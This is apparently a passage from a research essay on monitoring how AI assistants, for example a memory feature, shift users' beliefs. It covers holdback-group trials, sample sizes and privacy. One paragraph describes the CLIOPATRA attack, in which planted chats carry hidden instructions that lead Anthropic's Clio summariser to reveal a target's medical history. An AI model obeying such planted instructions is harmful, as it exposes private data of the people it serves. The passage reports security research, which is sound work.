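Stelling and colleagues assessed the written frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall using known methods. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

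Stelling and colleagues' criteria include a rule that could work for persuasion. A developer picks a measurable indicator of risk and decides beforehand what its safeguards must achieve if the indicator passes a certain value. It also commits to pausing if it can't meet that standard. The indicator could be a test score or the rate of severe cases in ordinary conversations. They also want developers to keep checking their safeguards after release, because threats can change even if the model's abilities don't.

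Developers mostly tie their triggers to the model, and neither OpenAI nor Google lists a rising rate of harm as a trigger. No developer scored above 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a number. Most developers scored close to zero for committing to look for risks they hadn't already identified.

Because the assessment covers written promises, a company may do more than its score suggests. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track emotional reliance, but OpenAI measured it and changed its model. The framework didn't require that change, and it wouldn't require OpenAI to delay a release if the share of users emotionally reliant on ChatGPT doubled next year.

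## What would monitoring need before it could do a gate's work?

A gate can stop a release. Monitoring can do the same job only if it shows that a product is harming people and obliges somebody to act. That takes eight things:

1. A defined adverse outcome and a baseline: someone has to decide beforehand which change would count as harm and measure where people stand, or the company can explain away any result.
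2. A measure of exposure: if hardly anyone used a feature, a reassuring average is weak evidence about those who did.
3. A comparison group: opinions also change because of news, friends and other products.
4. Repeated surveys of the same people, with separate results for vulnerable groups: chat records don't show what people believe a month later, and an average can hide a few people who are getting much worse.
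5. Pooling across companies: people use several assistants, and small effects from each can add up.
6. Independent access to the data: a company that finds harm may have to give up a popular feature.
7. A trigger fixed in advance: once a feature has customers, a worrying result is easy to dismiss.
8. Someone with the power to withdraw or change the product: without that person, the finding is only a report.

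Companies often get the first item on this list wrong, even in commercial tests. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, observes that companies tend to run comparisons for a long time and then end them without learning anything. It advises running long comparisons only with a clear objective.

Li and colleagues cover much of the list in their proposals for longitudinal evaluation, which studies use and its effects over time. They want studies to measure people at the start and repeatedly afterwards, and to change one thing, such as a memory setting, while keeping the rest of the product similar. They also distinguish between what the assistant does, how people use it and what happens to them. For example, an increase in requests for advice is a change in use, which doesn't by itself show that users are worse off.

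Some of this work could happen before launch. Testers could simulate long histories with different memory settings, pauses and changes of topic, and check whether the assistant grows more certain about something that remains unresolved. Simulated users can't show that real people become dependent, so Li and colleagues still want evidence from people, and would want more of it for a permanent personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task. They don't say which result should stop a launch or who would have to stop it.

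### A memory feature with a holdback group

Suppose a company with 900 million weekly users wants its assistant to remember past conversations. Memory could improve the assistant's advice, but it could also help the assistant repeat whatever a user already believes, including false ideas about health. To measure the effect of memory, the company needs to keep a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdback group, on the old version for comparison.

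The adverse outcome is a rise in average agreement with a fixed list of false health claims, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Almost everyone would regard such a rise as bad, which isn't true of a move to the political left or right. If opinions on a claim are spread evenly over the scale, even a half-point rise would move 4.5 million of the 900 million users past the midpoint.

By the sample-size formula, the company needs answers from about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting half a point. If 5% of the people it invites complete all the surveys, it has to send about 780,000 invitations per group. Some technology companies run tests of about this size. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a test of the search function in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, with about 667,000 users in each group. It was one of only two long-term tests of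 a single change that WeChat ran during the period studied, because such tests are expensive. WeChat could also measure the results from its own records, whereas measuring a change in belief requires asking people.

A university team writes the questions and surveys people before launch, after four weeks and after twelve. Four weeks is about the least that would be useful, because *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that uneven patterns take at least that long to appear. Stopping early can also exaggerate an effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test with about 300,000 users per group in which a clear drop in page views during the first week was no longer detectable by the end of the third. If weekly use shifts a belief and 90% of the accumulated shift carries over from each week to the next, the twelve-week survey would show about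 72% of the eventual shift.

The company records how many conversations each participant has and how many of those conversations draw on memory. If analysis takes two weeks, the company has its answer 14 weeks after launch. The number of people who use the feature before then depends on who gets it first. In this table, a user-week is one person having the feature for one week.

| Who gets memory at launch | Users with memory while the company waits | Exposure before the answer |
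|---|---|---|
| Everyone except a holdback group of 780,000 | about 899 million | 12.6 billion user-weeks |
| Only a random 780,000 | 780,000 | 10.9 million user-weeks |

The two designs detect a direct effect on users equally well, but launching to everyone exposes more than a thousand times as many people. A company that wants monitoring to replace a gate should therefore start with the small group, even though nearly all its customers then wait at least 14 weeks.

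It also has to fix the trigger. With 39,000 answers per group, the margin of error is about 0.35 point either way. The company could act on the same result in two ways:

| Rule | Chance that it rejects a harmless feature | Chance that it accepts a feature that adds half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw memory only if the whole margin of error is above zero | about 1 in 40 | about 1 in 5 |
| Expand memory only if the whole margin of error is below half a point | about 1 in 5 | about 1 in 40 |

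The expansion rule is the better substitute for a gate because, like the stricter kind of gate, it holds a feature back when the study is too small. However, it also makes one in five harmless features wait for a larger study.

If the result doesn't meet the expansion rule, a named executive has to switch memory off within a day, and a board committee or regulator has to be able to overrule the executive if they refuse. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, so the engineering is feasible. The company should also delete what the assistant remembered, since a later version could otherwise use it. Switching memory off wouldn't immediately restore anyone's beliefs. If 90% of the shift in beliefs persisted each week, about half would remain after seven weeks.

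### What a short trial of memory can and can't show

The closest published experiment is *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person an AI that remembered earlier sessions, one that didn't, or one that used answers from a survey. People felt closer to the AI as the days passed, whichever version they had, and memory made no detectable difference to this.

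Memory may have affected other outcomes. The rate at which people disclosed personal information grew faster with the version that had memory, and they accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions in a later task. These results were exploratory and weren't corrected for testing many outcomes, so they need repeating.

The researchers planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 7.5 points, fifteen times the shift in the worked example. The trial is good evidence that five days of memory doesn't greatly change how close people feel to an AI, but a company couldn't use it to rule out a small change across hundreds of millions of users.

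Studying vulnerable people would take even larger samples. If 1% of respondents have had a serious mental illness, each group in the holdback study would contain about 390 of them, which is enough to detect a 5-point shift but not a 1-point shift. Detecting a 1-point shift would take about 9,800 such people per group, and finding them through general invitations would require nearly 20 million invitations per group. The university team would do better to recruit them separately, with their consent, through clinics or patient organisations.

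Li and colleagues expect the objection that this kind of research is costly and may delay useful products. Paying 78,000 people $5 each per survey would cost about $1.2 million over three rounds. For a company with 900 million users, the 14-week delay would probably be a bigger problem than the expense.

### How the comparison can go wrong

Users who have a feature can influence people in the holdback group. A woman whose assistant has memory may repeat a false health claim to her brother, whose assistant doesn't. Suppose having memory makes someone half a point worse off, and having friends with memory adds another half point. After a full launch, people would be a whole point worse off than if the company had never released the feature. But people in a small holdback group would also have friends with memory, so the two groups would differ by only half a point, and the company would miss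 half the harm.

To reduce this problem in social networks, *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) proposes giving a feature to whole clusters of connected people and comparing them with clusters that don't have it. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) finds that this can greatly reduce the bias when people's connections are tightly grouped and social influence is strong, but helps less otherwise. A company that runs an assistant usually doesn't know who its users' friends are, but it could randomise by town.

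That would take more people, because people in the same town tend to have similar opinions. If 1% of the variation in opinions lies between towns, surveying 50 people in each town raises the number needed per group from 39,000 to about 58,000, spread across roughly 1,200 towns. Surveying 1,000 people in each town would raise it to about 430,000, so it is much better to survey fewer people in each of more towns.

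Holdback groups create a related problem when people use a feature together. In *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026), a connection between two users gets the new feature only if neither user is in the holdback group. If the company holds back 10% of its users, a small experiment gives people only about 90% of the exposure that a full launch would. Researchers can correct for this if they know who is connected to whom, which they might for an assistant that joins group chats.

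People also use several assistants. If 30% of the holdback group get the same effect from a rival's memory feature, the measured difference falls from 0.5 to 0.35 points, and detecting it takes about 80,000 people per group. Companies could ask their users the same questions on the same schedule and send the answers to one outside team, which would also ask people what other assistants they use. The team could then estimate the combined effect without showing any company its rivals' records.

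Monitoring should analyze heavy users separately. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. They sampled heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode separately from a random group, so that data from other users wouldn't obscure theirs. In the memory trial, the company should classify people by how much they used the assistant before launch. Memory may itself make people use the assistant more, in which case classifying them after launch would compare different kinds of people.

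A low response rate may be the most serious weakness in the worked example. Phang and colleagues warned that the people who answered their pop-up survey had chosen to take part. Suppose memory makes people slightly more attached to the assistant, so that 5.5% of them complete the surveys instead of 5%. If the extra respondents rate their agreement with false health claims 5 points higher than the others do, the average rises by about 0.45 point even though nobody has changed their mind. This is almost the whole effect the study was designed to detect. The university team should compare who answered in each group. A smaller paid sample with a high response rate may also deserve more trust than a huge one in which most people ignore the invitation.

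The questions can change opinions too. Someone who sees a claim about vaccines in a survey may then ask the assistant about it. Giving both groups the same survey removes any effect that is equal in both, but an assistant with memory might bring the subject up again weeks later. To check for this, the team could survey some people only at the end and see whether the difference between the versions is the same for them.

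None of these corrections works for an open-weight model running on private computers, because the developer can neither observe nor recall it. Researchers could still survey people about whether they use such models. But this monitoring can start only after the weights are published, so it can't replace a gate on the decision to publish them.

### Staggered launches, outside panels and donated chats

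A company that refuses to hold back a feature for long might accept a staggered launch, in which some towns or countries get it before others. The places still waiting serve as a comparison group, but only until the last of them gets the feature. If people use the feature weekly and 90% of its effect persists from one week to the next, a six-week gap captures just under half of the eventual effect. The launch order also has to be random. If the company starts with countries where it expects few complaints, it can't separate the feature's effect from differences between countries.

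Outside panels can measure what an assistant as a whole does to people. A holdback group shows only what memory adds, because both groups still use the assistant. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoided this limit by randomly assigning people to three weeks of either conversations with Replika, a companion app, or word games, then checking four weeks later whether they had carried on.

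Research on social media offers an example on a larger scale. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, researchers recruited people through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds and asked them to complete five surveys and share their activity on the platforms. One experiment in the project paid some users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election and others for only one week. A similar study could pay people to stop using an AI assistant, although those who depend on it most might refuse.

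Donated chats let researchers work without a company's cooperation. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who downloaded their complete histories with ChatGPT's export tool. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated about 138,000 conversations and also answered a survey. Such histories can cover years of use by the same person. Public collections are worse for tracking one person over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) had to link conversations in one such collection by disguised internet addresses, which are much less reliable than account logins.

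Records also correct what people report about themselves. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or partner. The multiple-choice question alone would have badly underestimated exposure. However, just 237 respondents shared their chats, and they may differ from those who didn't.

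Donated chats can therefore help researchers discover what to measure, but they are poorly suited to measuring small effects. Even if a company turned on memory for a random half of a 1,252-person panel, the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 4 points or more.

### How drug regulators combine a gate with monitoring

Drug regulators require trials before approval and keep monitoring drugs afterwards. These trials often include no more than a few thousand patients, so a side effect that occurs in one person in 10,000 may not appear until much later. After approval, doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and researchers search medical records for patterns. A regulator can demand further studies, add a warning or take the drug off the market.

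*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a similar system for AI, which would collect individuals' experiences and look for patterns in them. It wouldn't depend on company records, and users of open-weight models could contribute. It would suit harms that people recognise, such as a chatbot that encouraged a relative's delusion, but it may miss slow shifts in opinion because people may not notice them.

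The painkiller Vioxx shows why reports aren't enough even in medicine. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a randomised trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Individual reports could hardly have established this, because many people who have never taken the drug have heart attacks. False health beliefs are also common among people who don't use AI, so the memory trial needs a comparison group.

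The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. A pill keeps the same ingredients for years, while a company may update an assistant several times in the 14 weeks it takes to study one feature. The holdback design still works only if both groups receive all the other updates. Prescriptions record who took a drug and doctors diagnose heart attacks, but no comparable professional records when people change their opinions. Most drugs also affect only the person who takes them, whereas a false claim spreads to other people.

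People agree that a heart attack is bad, but they don't agree on which political opinions are. A government that could withdraw an assistant for moving voters in what it considered the wrong direction would have a dangerous power. Regulators could avoid part of this problem by acting only on false factual claims or unequal treatment of parties, though they would still have to decide which claims were false.

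Finally, a drug company can't sell its product until it has shown that the benefits outweigh the risks. Monitoring without a gate reverses the burden of proof, because the product is already on sale when someone tries to show that it does harm. The expansion rule in the memory example shifts the burden back to the company.

### Should anyone be monitoring beliefs?

The main objection to monitoring users' beliefs is that it is intrusive. A company that knew what each user thought about vaccines and elections, and how those opinions had changed, would have the information a manipulator wants. A government might demand the records. Li and colleagues warn against using safety to justify unlimited surveillance, and recommend collecting little data, with consent, and storing it securely for a limited time.

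One reply is to study groups instead of individuals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts see the descriptions without reading the conversations. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the final groups contained private data. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

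Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because Clio produces detailed text. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of the system. If Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, an attacker can plant 49 that closely resemble the target's. The group then contains only one real person, and the attacker hides instructions in the planted chats for the model to include that person's details in its description of the group. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the invented medical chats they targeted.

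Anthropic considers such an attack possible but very difficult in practice. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that the company doesn't reveal the period a study covers until afterwards, and that planted chats would have to be selected by random sampling. Outside testers at Imperial College London had two weeks with the data from one set of studies and couldn't identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider outside researchers or their acquaintances, who might know a study's design in advance.

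Sampling makes the attack much harder. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations, and the target's conversation would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. This protection weakens as monitoring covers more conversations. It also doesn't apply when Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, since authorised staff can then trace results to individual accounts.

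As a way to measure persuasion, Clio has the same limits as any study of transcripts. Using it to follow the same users from month to month would also create new privacy risks. Anthropic argues that nobody can combine several Clio studies to identify a person, partly because each study uses a different random sample. The company says it would have to reconsider that argument if Clio supported longitudinal research.

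Another reply is that the memory trial needs opinions only from people who agree to give them. Anthropic already interviews Claude users, and its privacy notice allows it to combine their answers with summaries of usage and to compare the same person's answers across studies. Researchers who collect donated chats can remove some risk before they receive anything. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), software on the participant's device deletes names and contact details before the upload, and participants can withdraw later.

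Consent doesn't remove the whole problem. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) points out that people tell chatbots things in private, and that using those words in research changes the terms on which they shared them. Many chats also describe a husband, a colleague or a child who never consented. For the memory trial, the university team could avoid most of these problems by collecting only survey answers and usage counts, without reading the chats.

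Having the university team hold the answers would also protect participants from the company. The company would know which users have memory, but only the team would see what participants believe, under random codes instead of names. The team would publish only the average for each group. One person can change an average of 39,000 answers by at most about 0.003 point. Adding random noise of roughly that size would give the mathematical guarantee that Clio lacks and barely affect a result with a margin of error of 0.35.

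Anthropic has tried a more limited form of independence. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The teams could publish findings that embarrassed the company, but the data stayed on Anthropic's servers and Anthropic decided which results to share. Anthropic also found the process slow and expensive. Elsewhere, outsiders get even less data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some developers publish general usage statistics but that disclosure is limited overall.

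Political opinions remain the hardest case, since a leak could get someone fired or, in some countries, jailed. A university team could ask only about health claims, but then it couldn't detect a political lean. It could instead ask each person one or two political questions, chosen at random, so that no one's record contained a full set of views. But if each person answered a tenth of the questions, the team would need ten times as many people to measure opinion on each question as precisely as if everyone answered them all.
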